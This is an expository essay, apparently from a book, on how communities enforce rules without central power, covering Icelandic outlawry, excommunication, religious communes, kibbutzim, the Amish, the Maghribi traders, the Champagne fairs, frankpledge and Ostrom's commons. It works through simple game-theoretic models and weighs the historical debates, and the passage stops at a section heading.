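Unlike Athens, whose magistrates could carry out a sentence, medieval Iceland had courts but no executive. Settlers, mostly from Norway, occupied the island between about 870 and 930 and governed themselves through assemblies until they submitted to the Norwegian crown in 1262–64. *Outcasting* (Hathaway and Shapiro, 2011) describes how the national assembly, the Allthing, met each June to make laws and hear cases. Iceland had no king, army, police or public prosecutor, so anyone who was wronged had to sue the offender in person. A plaintiff who won could obtain one of three sentences.

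| Sentence | What it meant for the offender | If the offender disobeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | Payment of three marks | Lesser outlawry |
| Lesser outlawry | Three years' banishment and loss of property | Full outlawry |
| Full outlawry | Exile for life, loss of property and of all legal protection | Anyone could kill the outlaw with impunity |

The law treated a full outlaw as already dead. The successful plaintiff had a duty to kill him, and anyone who sheltered him or helped him leave the country risked outlawry too. This rule against helpers was a metanorm of the kind Axelrod later simulated, though here too somebody had to take the trouble to sue the helper. The law also rewarded enforcement, giving the plaintiff part of the outlaw's property and letting an outlaw win a reprieve by killing three other outlaws.

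Private feuds continued, and parties sometimes abandoned a lawsuit to attack each other. Yet a plaintiff had good reason to go to court first. A man who killed an enemy in a feud could expect the relatives to retaliate, but if a court had already outlawed the enemy, the killing was legal and supporters were easier to find. Most offenders also had a great deal to lose, because few people could survive for long in a cold, poor country without property or neighbours.

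A powerful outlaw had both, at least for a while. *Hrafnkel's Saga*, written down in the thirteenth century, tells of a chieftain who kills a shepherd for riding his horse. The shepherd's cousin Sam takes the case to the Allthing, where chieftain after chieftain refuses to help him, until two brothers from another district lend him their men. Sam gets Hrafnkel outlawed, but Hrafnkel ignores the sentence and goes home, so Sam and his allies have to surprise him at his farm. Sam takes the farm but lets him live. Six years later, Hrafnkel returns with a new following and drives Sam out. Scholars regard the story as largely fiction, but its author evidently expected readers to believe that a verdict depended on the force a plaintiff could raise to carry it out. By the thirteenth century a few families held most of the chieftaincies and fought one another with small armies, and the courts could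 do little to restrain them.

### How a verdict coordinates private punishers

*What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2011) explains how a court can still be useful when it can't enforce its judgments. In the paper's model, two buyers regularly buy from the same seller, who can save money by delivering worse goods than promised. No authority can punish the seller, but each buyer can refuse to buy in the next round.

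Suppose the price is 10, an honest delivery costs the seller 5.5, and the seller's discount factor is 0.9. Each honest sale earns the seller 4.5. If the seller cheats one buyer and only that buyer stays away, the lost sale is worth 4.05 today, which is less than the 5.5 saved by cheating. If both buyers stay away, the loss is 8.1 and cheating doesn't pay. In general, with price P and delivery cost c, the seller fears a joint boycott but not a single one when

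δP/(1 + δ) < c < 2δP/(1 + 2δ)

The buyers therefore need to act together, but they may disagree about what counts as cheating. One may regard a late delivery as a breach while the other considers it acceptable. A public verdict settles the question because both buyers know that the court has called the delivery wrongful, and each knows that the other knows. Merchants' boycotts depend on this kind of agreement.

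The second buyer must still be willing to give up a useful purchase because the seller wronged the first. Hadfield and Weingast argue that joining the boycott is a signal. A buyer who refuses shows the others that the arrangement is no longer worth that buyer's while. The others conclude that future boycotts will fail, and the seller can then cheat them all, including the one who refused. A buyer will make the sacrifice only if the rules are likely to protect that buyer too. Hadfield and Weingast infer from this that the rules must be general, stable and impersonal, and that the court must be open to everyone's complaints, all qualities that philosophers associate with the rule of law.

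This is an elegant answer to second-order free riding, but it assumes that a boycott needs every buyer to join and that everybody notices if one doesn't. That is rarely true outside small groups. Among thousands of farmers, one who quietly sold food to an outlaw would change little, and his neighbours might never find out. *Collective Punishment* (2011), a companion paper by Hadfield and Weingast, applies the theory to real societies without central enforcement, including medieval Iceland. Iceland's rule against helping outlaws suggests that its lawmakers did not trust the signal alone.

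### Outcasting

Hathaway and Shapiro use "outcasting" to mean enforcing law by denying lawbreakers the benefits of social cooperation and membership instead of using force. They developed the idea to answer the complaint that international law isn't really law because it has no police. Their modern examples include treaties whose members restrict trade with nonmembers. The medieval Catholic Church fits the definition better than Iceland, where anyone could kill a full outlaw.

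Church courts could impose minor excommunication, which barred a person from the sacraments, or major excommunication, which forbade other Christians to talk, eat or do business with that person. They had no authority to put anyone to death. The offender had a right to a warning, a hearing and an appeal. Canon lawyers described the penalty as medicine and held that a court should not use it against a man too poor to pay his debts.

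Excommunication was not always enough by itself, and when it failed the Church turned to kings. In England, a bishop could ask the royal government to imprison an excommunicate who still held out after forty days, and officials ordered the sheriff to do so without asking whether the Church was right. Louis IX of France refused such requests because he thought granting them would lead to grave injustices.

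Hathaway and Shapiro argue that force becomes necessary when the sanction depends on the outcast's obedience. Banishment works only if the person leaves, whereas people can refuse to trade with someone without that person's agreement. They also accept that outcasting is weak against those who already receive little from the group. Their example is Burma, which in 2011 was so isolated that other states had few benefits left to withdraw. Outcasting is also weak against a member who contributes a great deal, because expelling them hurts everyone else. The token game shows this on a small scale.

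Exclusion also requires people to recognise the outcast. In a thinly populated country news of a judgment could travel with those returning from the assembly, but an offender who can take a new name escapes. (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, propose giving AI agents a lasting identity so that there is something to sanction.)

### Rules that make membership expensive

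Life outside the community was already hard for Icelanders. But a member of a small community in a prosperous country who tires of the work can leave and find a job. Even so, many such communities make membership more burdensome than it needs to be.

Strict religious groups ask members to wear strange clothes, give up alcohol or avoid ordinary amusements. These sacrifices seem wasteful because nobody receives what the members give up. The economist Laurence Iannaccone argued in *Sacrifice and Stigma* (1992) that worship and mutual help depend on other people's enthusiasm, so half-hearted members lower the value of the group for everyone. Because a congregation can't easily measure enthusiasm, it judges commitment by sacrifices it can see.

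In an invented example, a group has committed and casual members. Membership is worth 4 to each casual member. It is worth 10 to each committed member while the casual ones are present, and 18 once they leave. A rule that reduces this value by 5 for every member drives the casual ones out, since they would lose 1 by staying. The committed members then get 18 − 5 = 13, which is more than the original 10. A reduction of 9 would leave them worse off than before the rule. Iannaccone added a second effect. Rules about dress or diet that put outsiders off leave members with less to do elsewhere, so they take more part in the group. In the exclusion formula, such rules lower W.

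Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler tested the theory in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (2003). They collected records of 83 communes in the nineteenth-century United States, 30 religious and 53 secular, and counted the sacrifices each demanded, such as celibacy or giving up meat and private possessions. Religious communes demanded more than twice as many on average. The religious communes that demanded more lasted longer, but the number of sacrifices made no difference to how long secular communes survived.

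The secular result is hard for Iannaccone's theory to explain. If burdensome rules work by putting off the uncommitted, they should do so whether or not anyone invokes God. Alternatively, belief may lead people both to accept hard rules and to work hard for one another, in which case the rules themselves need not have any effect. Sosis favours a combination of the two explanations, in which a sacrifice binds people more firmly when they consider it sacred, because they stop asking whether it is worthwhile. A secular commune has to defend its ban on coffee with reasons, and its members can find the reasons poor. We can't tell from the data which explanation is right, because founders chose the rules and members chose the communes. A commune that lasted longer also had more time to add rules and leave records of them.

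A later experiment separates ritual from belief a little better. Sosis and Bradley Ruffle, in *Religious Ritual and Cooperation* (2003), studied kibbutzim, Israeli communities whose members traditionally shared work and income. They told pairs of anonymous members from the same kibbutz that both had access to an envelope holding 100 shekels, and each chose how much to take. If the two asked for more than 100 in total, they got nothing. Otherwise, the researchers increased the remainder by half and divided it equally between them. Members of religious kibbutzim took less than members of secular ones, and the difference came mainly from the men, who are expected under Orthodox practice to pray together every day. Women on the same kibbutzim presumably held much the same beliefs, so belief alone is an unlikely explanation. But men who joined communal prayer often may have been more cooperative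 to begin with.

### Keeping people in

The Amish, a Protestant group in North America, combine demanding rules with a well-defined form of exclusion. Each congregation has its own unwritten code on dress and technology, and most forbid owning a car. Young people choose as adults whether to be baptised, and the Amish generally do not shun those who leave before baptism. A baptised member who breaks the code and refuses to repent faces excommunication and shunning until they make a full confession. Other members will not eat at the same table as a shunned person, accept a ride from them, or take goods directly from them, though they may still talk to them and help them in need.

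Most Amish children, by common estimates 85% or more, eventually join the church. Screening explains only part of this, because they were raised in the community rather than choosing it from outside. They grew up speaking a German dialect at home and usually left school at about 14, and nearly everyone they know is Amish. An adult who leaves after baptism may lose both daily contact with their parents and a job in the family business. This upbringing teaches the belief and also makes the outside world harder to enter, so the high retention rate alone doesn't show whether people stay because they believe or because leaving is hard.

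Kibbutzim that shared income equally risked losing their most productive members, since an engineer earned the same as a dishwasher and could earn much more in Tel Aviv. The economist Ran Abramitzky examined how these communities coped in *The Mystery of the Kibbutz* (2018). Shirking was easier to deal with, because members worked and ate together in settlements of a few hundred people, where neighbours noticed an idler and talked about him. Kibbutzim also put applicants through a trial period, partly because equal sharing appeals most to people who expect to earn little. Abramitzky found that people who moved to a kibbutz from a city had tended to earn less than other city residents.

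Kibbutzim relied on common property to keep their most productive members. Members did not own their homes and had little savings, and anyone who left gave up a share in everything the community had built. Abramitzky found that skilled and educated members were still the most likely to leave, but richer kibbutzim kept more of their people. In the 1980s a financial crisis left many kibbutzim with heavy debts, which made membership worth less. The worst affected were more likely to abandon equal sharing later. By about 2010 most kibbutzim paid members according to their work.

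This is better evidence than the commune records because the crisis changed what members stood to lose by leaving without directly changing what they believed. Belief also mattered, since kibbutzim from the more strongly socialist movement tended to keep equal sharing longer. Conviction seems to have delayed the move away from equal sharing, but these communities still needed to offer members something they could not get elsewhere.

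### Dissenters, bad rules and exiles

A group can use exclusion to defend any rule, good or bad. Under canon law, heretics were excommunicated automatically, without a trial, so a person punished for an opinion had less protection than a debtor. One of the potsherds cast to ostracise Themistocles insults him for his supposed sexual habits. Plutarch tells of an illiterate voter who didn't recognise Aristides and asked him to write "Aristides" on his sherd, saying he didn't know the man but was tired of hearing everyone call him "the Just". The story may well be invented, but nothing in the procedure would have stopped such a voter. Where members depend on the group for nearly everything, as among the Amish, a person who thinks a rule is wrong has strong reasons to keep quiet, and others may take that silence for agreement.

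A group that excludes someone also gives up whatever hold it had over them. When the Persian king Xerxes marched on Athens in 480 BC, the Athenians recalled the men they had expelled. Plutarch writes that they did so chiefly for fear that Aristides would join the enemy and bring other citizens over with him. Plutarch thought they had misjudged Aristides, who had been urging the Greeks to fight for their freedom even before the recall. Themistocles, who had led the Athenians against Persia, later fled a charge of treason and died in the Persian empire.

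Icelanders faced the same danger from outlaws who had nothing left to lose and might band together. The offer of a reprieve to any outlaw who killed three others would have made it risky for outlaws to trust one another.

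## Shared reputation and collective liability among merchants

Exclusion works only if the people who might deal with an offender know about the offence and are willing to turn him away. Merchants who traded overseas found both conditions hard to meet, because a cheat, his victim and his next employer might live in three different ports. Under shared reputation, all members of a group learn of a cheat and refuse to deal with him. Under collective liability, a whole group answers for one member's offence, which gives the others a reason to control him. Some economists believe these two methods made long-distance trade possible in the Middle Ages, but their critics give much more of the credit to ordinary courts.

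### Agents across the sea

The Maghribi traders were Jewish merchants from the Muslim west, mainly North Africa and Sicily, who did business across the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. A trader in Fustat (Old Cairo) could avoid a long voyage by asking a trader in Palermo to sell his goods. But the Palermo agent could report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference, and the owner had no easy way to check.

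The economist Avner Greif argued in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989) that the traders deterred agents from cheating by forming what he called a coalition. Members hired one another as agents, wrote letters about how agents behaved, and refused to hire anyone who had cheated a member. If a known cheat then traded on his own account, his agents could rob him without damaging their own reputations, which left him much like an outlaw. Greif's evidence came from the Cairo Geniza, a storeroom in a Fustat synagogue where people left discarded papers that might contain the name of God, including hundreds of business letters.

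A simplified model shows what such a boycott is worth. An agent earns a wage w in each period that he works and nothing when he is out of work. He can steal goods worth a once, in place of that period's wage. His employer then dismisses him, and in each later period he finds a new job with probability h. As before, δ is the discount factor. A lifetime of honest work is worth V = w/(1 − δ). The prospects of a dismissed agent, U, satisfy U = hV + (1 − h)δU, so U = hV/(1 − δ + δh). He stays honest if V is at least a + δU, which simplifies to

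w ≥ a(1 − δ + δh)

Suppose a is 100 and δ is 0.9. If nobody rehires cheats, a wage of 10 keeps the agent honest. If a cheat has an even chance of finding work each period, the wage must be 55. A merchant who expects to make 40 from each venture before paying an agent can afford to hire one in the first case but not in the second.

These figures show that the members gain together from a boycott, but not that each gains by joining it. If everyone else refuses to hire a cheat, the one merchant who hires him can also keep him honest for 10, since the cheat has nowhere else to go, so that merchant has no reason to prefer an honest applicant. Greif answered that jobs also end for innocent reasons, such as a bankruptcy or a change in trade routes. An honest agent who loses his job this way can find another, but a known cheat cannot. The job is therefore worth less to the cheat, and he is more tempted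 to steal again.

*Enforcing Cooperation Among Medieval Merchants* (Harbord 2006) sets out the full version of this model. If each job has a one in ten chance of ending in any period, and an honest agent then has an even chance of finding another, the honest agent needs a wage of about 11 and a known cheat needs 19. Each merchant therefore avoids the cheat to save money. Because nobody has to punish merchants who break the boycott, the second-order free rider problem disappears, at least in the model.

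Harbord noticed that this reasoning explains why other merchants avoid a cheat, but not why the victim dismisses him. If only the victim knows about the theft and a replacement is hard to find, the victim does better to keep the agent, and an agent who foresees this will steal. Harbord found a remedy in Greif's own account, in which the traders shut a cheat out until he compensated his victim and then dealt with him again. In Harbord's model, the compensation is at least as large as the gain from cheating but smaller than what future work is worth to the agent, so the agent prefers to pay.

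This arrangement also handles mistakes better, because a group that permanently expels anyone it suspects will gradually lose useful partners. However, the arrangement gives merchants a reason to invent thefts to collect compensation. Harbord suggests that the traders discouraged this by allowing anyone to cheat a merchant accused of cheating.

### Two readings of the same letters

The Maghribis became a standard example of commerce without courts, and the World Bank opened its *World Development Report* of 2002 with them. Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, objected that the traders took their disputes to Jewish courts and sometimes to Muslim judges. Many business friends also formed partnerships by legal contract. Edwards and Ogilvie concluded that none of Greif's examples showed that a coalition had existed.

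Greif (2008) responded in *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* by counting the court documents in a published collection. Of the 745 documents, 29 came from courts. Seventeen of these had nothing to do with trade, including 13 about the estates of dead traders, which by law had to go to court. Only three recorded disputes between merchants and agents, and another three might have been connected with such disputes. Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, then checked the cases his critics had cited and found at most four agency disputes among Maghribis, one of which Edwards and Ogilvie had cited 13 times.

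| Point in dispute | Greif's count | Edwards and Ogilvie's position |
|---|---|---|
| Did the traders take agents to court? | 3 to 6 court documents out of 745 | Muslim courts used Arabic script, so many cases may never have reached the Geniza |
| Was the group closed? | 6 to 10 Muslim partners and agents, against at least 550 Maghribis | Traders did business with outsiders, and the group had no clear boundary |
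| Did agency rest on contracts? | About 75% of agency relations had no legal contract | Many informal partners also had formal partnerships with each other |

Greif doubted that the missing Arabic papers could change his conclusions much. In the eleventh century, Jews still took most civil cases to Jewish courts, which wrote in Hebrew characters. Legal records are also the largest group of historical documents in the Geniza. Nahray ben Nissim, a leading trader of the period, used both Jewish and Muslim courts in cases about estates, but Greif found no sign that Nahray ever sued an agent.

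The two sides also disagree about individual letters. Abun ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, was accused of embezzling a Maghribi elder's money. He complained that a former associate was ashamed to receive his letters and that no one would go into business with him. Edwards and Ogilvie treated this as a legal case because in one translation someone had heard the charge in a "court". According to Greif, the Arabic word is *majlis*, which could mean any hall where people gathered. The historian Jessica Goldberg, whose research Greif's critics relied on, also believed that the accusation had cost Abun his business ties. Greif's reading is more convincing, but the case also shows how unfair the method could be, since Goldberg found that Abun had little success in rebuilding his network even after he cleared his name.

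In another case, a merchant in Fustat accused Yahya ben Musa, his agent in Tunisia, of keeping the proceeds of a sale. People who owed Yahya money then stopped paying him. Greif takes this as proof of collective punishment. He notes that the merchant had already appealed to the court several times in vain and was now threatening to tell Jewish communities "in east and west" what Yahya had done. Yet the merchant kept going back to the court, and Yahya wanted a hearing there to clear his name. Greif himself says that courts publicised misconduct and helped to define it. This is close to Hadfield and Weingast's idea that a verdict can coordinate private punishers even if the court can't enforce it.

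Concern for reputation could also affect how merchants behaved before anyone cheated. Khalluf ben Musa sold another trader's pepper at a low price because he feared that people would suspect him if he waited, and then got a better price for his own. He shared the gain with the other trader, although the law did not require it and he was planning to do less business with him. Greif thinks he was protecting his reputation within the group, while Edwards and Ogilvie think he only wanted to end a partnership without complications, and the letters fit either explanation.

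The small number of lawsuits can't settle the argument, because agents may have behaved out of fear of the courts, just as Gächter's laboratory players may have behaved out of fear of punishment they rarely saw. Greif accepts this point and relies more on the contracts the traders chose. Most traders used "formal friendship", in which two merchants sold each other's goods without pay. An unpaid agent had little legal liability, so a merchant who was counting on a judge to protect him would probably have chosen another kind of contract.

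The two sides have since moved closer together. In their 2012 article, Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some of the traders formed a web of trusted associates that helped to enforce agreements. They deny that it was exclusive or had a clearly defined membership, and they think the traders combined reputation with the law much as European merchants did. Greif says he never claimed that the Maghribis did without courts. The two sides still disagree about how closed the group was, how often uninvolved merchants joined in a punishment, and whether any of this was peculiar to the Maghribis.

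Greif compares the Maghribi traders with the Genoese. He believes the Genoese depended more on courts and on the victim's own refusal to deal with a cheat again. About 15% of the content of Maghribi letters is about how other traders behaved, while a historian of a Genoese family archive found no letter among thousands that gave details of a deal to anyone outside it. But that archive dates from the sixteenth century. Greif also notes that between 1155 and 1164, non-Genoese agents handled at least 18% of the value that Genoese merchants sent abroad through agents. This figure is from the right period, but it comes from notaries' contracts, whereas the Maghribi evidence comes from private letters. Greif traces the contrast to collectivist beliefs among the Maghribis and individualist ones in Genoa. This explanation is the weakest part of his case, because the two groups also differed in many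 other ways, including the courts available to them.

Goldberg (2011), in *Making Reputation Work*, concluded that the business community did use reputation to enforce agreements, but that reputation did not play the role Greif proposed. The legal scholar Lisa Bernstein (2019) offers an explanation that doesn't require a closed coalition. In *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks*, she studied more than 200 letters and described the traders as local clusters joined by a few strong ties. A merchant in Palermo only had to know somebody who could find out about a trader in Fustat. If she is right, a reputation can travel a long way without a strict membership list and without everyone hearing every piece of news. Her network shows how the trade could have worked with little help from courts, but it doesn't prove that the trade did work that way.

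### Judges at the Champagne fairs

Letters are of little use to merchants who have no acquaintances in common, and many such merchants met at the fairs of Champagne, now in north-eastern France. From about 1180 these were the most important markets in Europe. Six fairs a year, each lasting about six weeks, rotated among four towns, and Italian merchants came to exchange spices and luxuries for Flemish and French cloth.

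In 1990 Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast proposed a model of how strangers could trust one another at the medieval Champagne fairs. Before a deal, each merchant pays a private judge a small fee to find out whether the other has an unpaid judgment against him. If both have clean records, they trade. If one cheats, the other can complain to the judge, but only if he paid for the enquiry. The judge decides how much the cheat owes but has no power to collect it. If the cheat refuses to pay, the judge records the refusal, and the next merchant who asks will turn him away.

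Suppose a merchant can gain 20 by cheating, and honest trade is worth 5 to him in each later period. With a discount factor of 0.9, that future trade is worth 45 today. An award between 20 and 45 removes the gain from cheating, but he would still rather pay it than lose his future trade. The fee rule is also important because if merchants could complain without first enquiring, each would be tempted to skip the enquiry, and nobody would notice a cheat's bad record.

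The fairs are a poor example of this ingenious model. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011) found in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?* that the supposed private judges, the fair-wardens, were officials appointed by the counts of Champagne. The wardens first appear in the records in 1174. By the 1260s they could fine debtors, imprison them and confiscate their goods, and a merchant who lost could appeal to higher courts. In 1306, for example, a Genoese merchant appealed to the Parlement of Paris after the wardens rejected his claim against another Italian.

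Merchants also had a choice of public courts. A charter of 1252 let foreign traders at Provins take a case to the town's court instead of the count's, and a Florentine went there in 1278 to declare that he had been repaid a debt. A local priory had jurisdiction for the first seven days of the autumn fair, and its court was so popular that it sat until midnight on the seventh. Edwards and Ogilvie point out that these courts competed for business, which gave them a reason to treat foreigners fairly.

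They do not claim that reputation was irrelevant, and their account of the early fairs partly resembles the private-judge model. Before 1260, a debtor who fled Champagne was mostly beyond the reach of its courts, but he could stay safe only by giving up the best market in Europe. Milgrom, North and Weingast seem to have been wrong about who the judges were but partly right about why a merchant who had gone home might still pay his debts.

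The fairs also show the danger of relying on a ruler for protection. The fairs made the counts rich, so the counts protected visiting merchants. In 1285 the county passed to the French crown, which had wars to fund. Royal officials arrested the Flemish merchants at the Lagny fair in January 1297 and sold their goods, and the crown repeatedly extracted money from the Italians. Combined tax revenue from five of the fairs fell from 8,383 livres in 1296 to 3,320 in 1298–99.

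### Ten men who answered for one another

Medieval rulers often did not know enough to find an offender, but his neighbours usually did. Frankpledge, which spread over much of England after the Norman Conquest, used that knowledge. Most men and boys over twelve had to belong to a tithing, a group of about ten or, in some districts, a whole village. Clergy and men of high rank were generally exempt. If a member committed a crime and fled, the rest had to produce him or pay a fine. The sheriff, or a lord who had acquired the right, regularly held a "view of frankpledge" to check that everyone who should belong to a tithing did.

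Frankpledge gave neighbours a reason to watch one another, but it did not end free riding within the tithing. If nine men would owe 90 pence for failing to catch the tenth, and catching him would take 20 pence worth of effort, together they would save 70 pence by going after him. But each man would rather pay his 10 pence share than do the whole job alone. The men therefore had to share the work, which is easier for nine neighbours than for a large town.

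Collective liability can also lead a group to protect the offender. The usual penalty for a serious crime was hanging, and men who had grown up with the fugitive might well prefer to pay the fine or keep quiet about the crime, so the authorities also punished concealment. The system suited settled villages, where people could watch each other. It lost most of its role in policing by the end of the Middle Ages, as people moved about more and the crown relied increasingly on constables and justices of the peace.

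### Any merchant from the same town

Greif argued that medieval towns used a similar method on one another, which he called the community responsibility system. Suppose a merchant from Florence borrows money in London and goes home without repaying it. The lender complains to a London court, which asks Florence to make the debtor pay. If Florence does nothing, London seizes the goods of any Florentine it can find. Florence can then pay the debt and recover the money from the defaulter, or stop trading with London.

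If the debt is 100 and trade with London is worth 20 a period to Florence, then with a discount factor of 0.9 the trade is worth 200. Florence does better to pay the debt and punish its own merchant than to lose the trade. The merchant foresees this, so he has less reason to default. The lender only needs to know which town he comes from, so two strangers who will never meet again can still do business. The repeated game is between their towns, which will deal with each other again. In theory, this also gives a local court a selfish reason to be fair to foreigners, since its own citizens have goods within the foreigners' reach.

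The threat weakens when the debt is large or the trade between the towns is small. Seizure also harms people who have done nothing wrong. A wool merchant could lose his stock because of a man he had never met, and the more business he did abroad, the more he stood to lose. Some innocent merchants could influence the guilty by refusing to vouch for unreliable colleagues or by pressing the town's court to act. A small trader with no voice in his town's government could do neither. Many towns negotiated charters and treaties to protect their citizens from such seizures.

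Greif thinks the system declined because it had helped trade grow. As towns became larger and more numerous, it was harder to tell where a merchant came from and easier for an individual to borrow at his neighbours' risk. Rich merchants, who had the most property abroad, also grew tired of being liable for other people's debts. In England, a statute of 1275 forbade towns and fairs to seize the goods of anyone from within the kingdom for a debt he neither owed nor had guaranteed. Statutes of 1283 and 1285 instead let creditors register a debt before a town official and, if the debtor failed to pay, have his goods sold or have him imprisoned.

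Edwards and Ogilvie also dispute Greif's account of the Champagne fairs, one of his main examples. Greif believed that the fair authorities left visiting merchants under the laws of their home communities. But merchants came to the fairs for about sixty years before any group is known to have had its own consul there, and most groups never had one. The wardens did threaten to ban whole towns from the fairs, but only after at least three letters, and the town could appeal. By 1260 the fairs had been flourishing for eighty years, yet Edwards and Ogilvie found only two mentions of such bans before that date, neither over an ordinary commercial debt.

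The bans were also fairly easy to resist. London once put the wardens off for seven years, and Florence once replied that it was too busy to deal with an unpaid debt. Merchants from Cahors attended the fairs in 1264 despite a ban. Creditors kept paying for the procedure, so they must have thought it sometimes worked, but it can't explain the fairs' early success.

Edwards and Ogilvie conclude that the bans belonged to the public legal system, not to merchant communities. When the wardens' messengers took a claim to the merchants' guild in Siena in 1294, the guild sent them to the city's chief magistrate because he had more power. This evidence refutes the idea that merchants ran the system without the state. It is weaker evidence against the idea that a threat to innocent people can get a foreign court to act, because the wardens were making that threat.

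One of their cases shows how far the blame could spread. In 1299 the wardens asked the mayor of London to arrest a Florentine over a debt to a merchant from Prato. The mayor heard the Florentine's side and decided that he owed nothing. The wardens then threatened to ban the merchants of London, who were neither the Florentine's partners nor his countrymen. The London merchants faced the same loss whether the mayor had judged the case correctly or was protecting a cheat.

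### Diamonds on a handshake

"Opting Out of the Legal System" (Bernstein, 1992) studies a modern test of shared reputation among diamond dealers in New York. Dealers often hand over valuable stones on little more than a spoken promise, and diamonds are easy to hide and hard to trace. A lawsuit is slow and public, and may come too late for a dealer who needs his money at once to pay somebody else.

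Members of the city's Diamond Dealers Club agree to take their disputes to the club's arbitrators instead of the courts. The arbitrators keep a case private as long as the loser pays, so a dealer who pays can keep his reputation. If he does not pay, the club posts his name and picture, and other diamond exchanges around the world do the same. This gives him a strong reason to pay, as did the Maghribi practice of readmitting a cheat who had paid compensation.

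The club shows that shared reputation can support very valuable trade in a country with working courts. It is weaker evidence that reputation would be enough without them, because a New York court can enforce an arbitrator's award and a dealer who steals diamonds may be arrested. Many dealers were Orthodox Jews from families long in the trade, so a cheat risked his standing in his religious community and his children's prospects as well as his business. Bernstein saw that these ties were already becoming less important and that the exchanges were relying more on formal ways of spreading information.

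In 2017 the legal scholar Barak Richman argued that trust among the New York dealers had largely broken down as the business became more global and less profitable. The wage model may explain why falling profits would weaken trust even if news of cheating still reached everyone. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a complete boycott of cheats, a dealer who makes 10 a period can be trusted with stones worth 100. If his earnings fall to 5, he can be trusted with only 50.

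## Monitoring and fines in village commons

A merchant who distrusts an agent can hire someone else, but farmers who draw water from the same canal usually cannot replace one another. The water is a common-pool resource because it is hard to keep people from using it, and whatever one person takes is no longer there for the rest. Pastures, forests, fisheries and groundwater are also common-pool resources. In the token game the pool paid everyone equally, so a player could free ride only by giving too little. A user of a common can also free ride by taking too much.

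Hardin expected herdsmen to ruin a pasture that was open to all, but many villages never left theirs open. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a regulation of 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. The official who enforced it kept half the fines. In *Governing the Commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) compared long-lived arrangements like this one with others that had failed. She began by looking for particular rules that the successful ones shared and could not find any, as she recalled in a chapter of *Property Rights and Land Policies*, edited by Ingram and Hong (2009). What they did share was more general, and she called these regularities design principles:

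1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and what users take is in proportion to the labour, materials or money they put in.
3. Most people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
4. The monitors who watch the resource and its users are users themselves or answer to them.
5. Users who break a rule are likely to face graduated sanctions, which depend on how serious the offence was and on its context.
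6. Users and officials can settle disputes quickly and cheaply close to home.
7. Outside governments do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules.
8. In larger systems, small groups run their own affairs within bigger organisations that handle what the groups have in common.

Ostrom described her list of design principles as "still quite speculative". The principles on monitoring and sanctions surprised her most, because each villager should have been tempted to leave that work to the others. Her cases suggest that villagers did it anyway because the rules made it easy and sometimes provided payment for it.

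### Closed mountains in Japan

Ostrom's Japanese evidence comes from Margaret McKean's study of Hirano, Nagaike and Yamanaka, three mountain villages that depended on common land for timber, thatch, fodder and fertiliser. The villages opened this land only on days the headman announced, so anyone found there at another time was plainly breaking the rules. Most villages hired "detectives", who rode through the commons every day in pairs. In some villages this was one of the most respected jobs a young man could have, and in others all the eligible men took turns.

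It was also hard to cheat at the harvests. In one village, each household sent one adult to cut winter fodder. The cutters waited for the temple bell, then advanced across their zone in a line, swinging their sickles in step. When the grass had dried, they tied it into equal bundles and drew lots for them. Neighbours worked a few feet apart, so they could watch each other without special effort.

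A detective who caught an occasional offender could quietly demand some cash and sake for himself. The offender also lost what he had cut and had to pay the village to get back his tools and horse. Fines ranged from very low to extremely high, depending on how serious the offence was and how willingly the offender made amends. The village could ostracise the worst offenders and, as a last resort, banish them.

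Ostrom reports that people mostly obeyed the rules, though she gives no figures for Japan. Offences were most common just before opening day, when villagers grew impatient and the detectives were well supplied with sake. A former detective in Hirano remembered finding thirty people in the closed commons at once, including the heads of leading households. They were cutting poles for their vegetables because they thought the headman had set the opening day too late to save the crop. He still fined them, but in the form of a donation to the village school.

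During the depression of the 1930s, nearly everyone in Yamanaka stole from the commons, and nearly everyone knew it. Inspectors who saw the thefts kept quiet because they felt sorry for the thieves and believed the trouble would pass. The thieves tried to limit what they took, and the commons survived. One strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is to answer a single defection by defecting in every later round. The villagers could be more forgiving than that because they knew why their neighbours were stealing and could see that the forest would recover.

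### Water turns and water courts in Spain

On the canals around Valencia, Spain, farmers irrigate in a fixed order when water is short. Each takes as much as he needs, as long as he wastes none. The next farmer waits nearby, because he will miss his turn if his gate is shut when the water arrives. He can see whether the man ahead is cheating, and his presence discourages that man from taking water after his turn ends. Hired ditch-riders also patrol the canals under a "syndic", whom the farmers elect and who must farm land on the same canal. Written counts of the irrigators' offences survive.

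This monitoring also benefits the people who do it. Ostrom argues that most villagers follow the rules only as long as most others do, so each needs to know how often the others cheat. A farmer who watches the canal learns this even if he catches no one.

Farmers who disagree can go to the Tribunal de las Aguas, a water court that has met for centuries on Thursday mornings outside Valencia's cathedral. The syndics of seven canals sit as judges, and there are no lawyers. A presiding officer questions the people involved, and the court decides on the spot in front of onlookers. The syndic whose canal is in dispute does not vote. In nearby Murcia, which has about thirty irrigation communities, officials draw the names of a new panel by lot every month. Ostrom thought courts like these mattered because people who have written a rule together may still interpret it differently. Farmers also sometimes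 fought over water, and quick hearings gave them an alternative.

The best early figures come from Castellón, where irrigators had similar institutions. The historian Thomas Glick examined its surviving books of fines, which record 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Guards brought about two-thirds of the cases and farmers the rest. Some 42% of the offences were attempts to get water illegally, and most of the others involved damage, such as flooding a road. Ostrom estimated that about 1,000 irrigators each had 25 chances a year to steal water. With roughly 200 recorded thefts a year, the theft rate would be 0.8%, or 3.2% if the guards missed three thefts for every one they caught.

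That estimate probably makes the farmers look more honest than they were, since on many of those 25,000 occasions they would have had no need to steal. Ostrom also calculated that about a third of them would have had an encounter with a guard over a year, so being caught breaking some rule was fairly common even though stealing was rare on any given day.

The regulations allowed high fines, but officials rarely charged more than a few pennies, and they varied the amount with the offence, the state of the economy and probably the offender's means. The accuser received a third of the fine and the syndic the rest. Such a small reward can't have been much of an incentive to report offences, so the guards' wages and the farmers' interest in their own water were probably more important.

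### Why a small first fine can be enough

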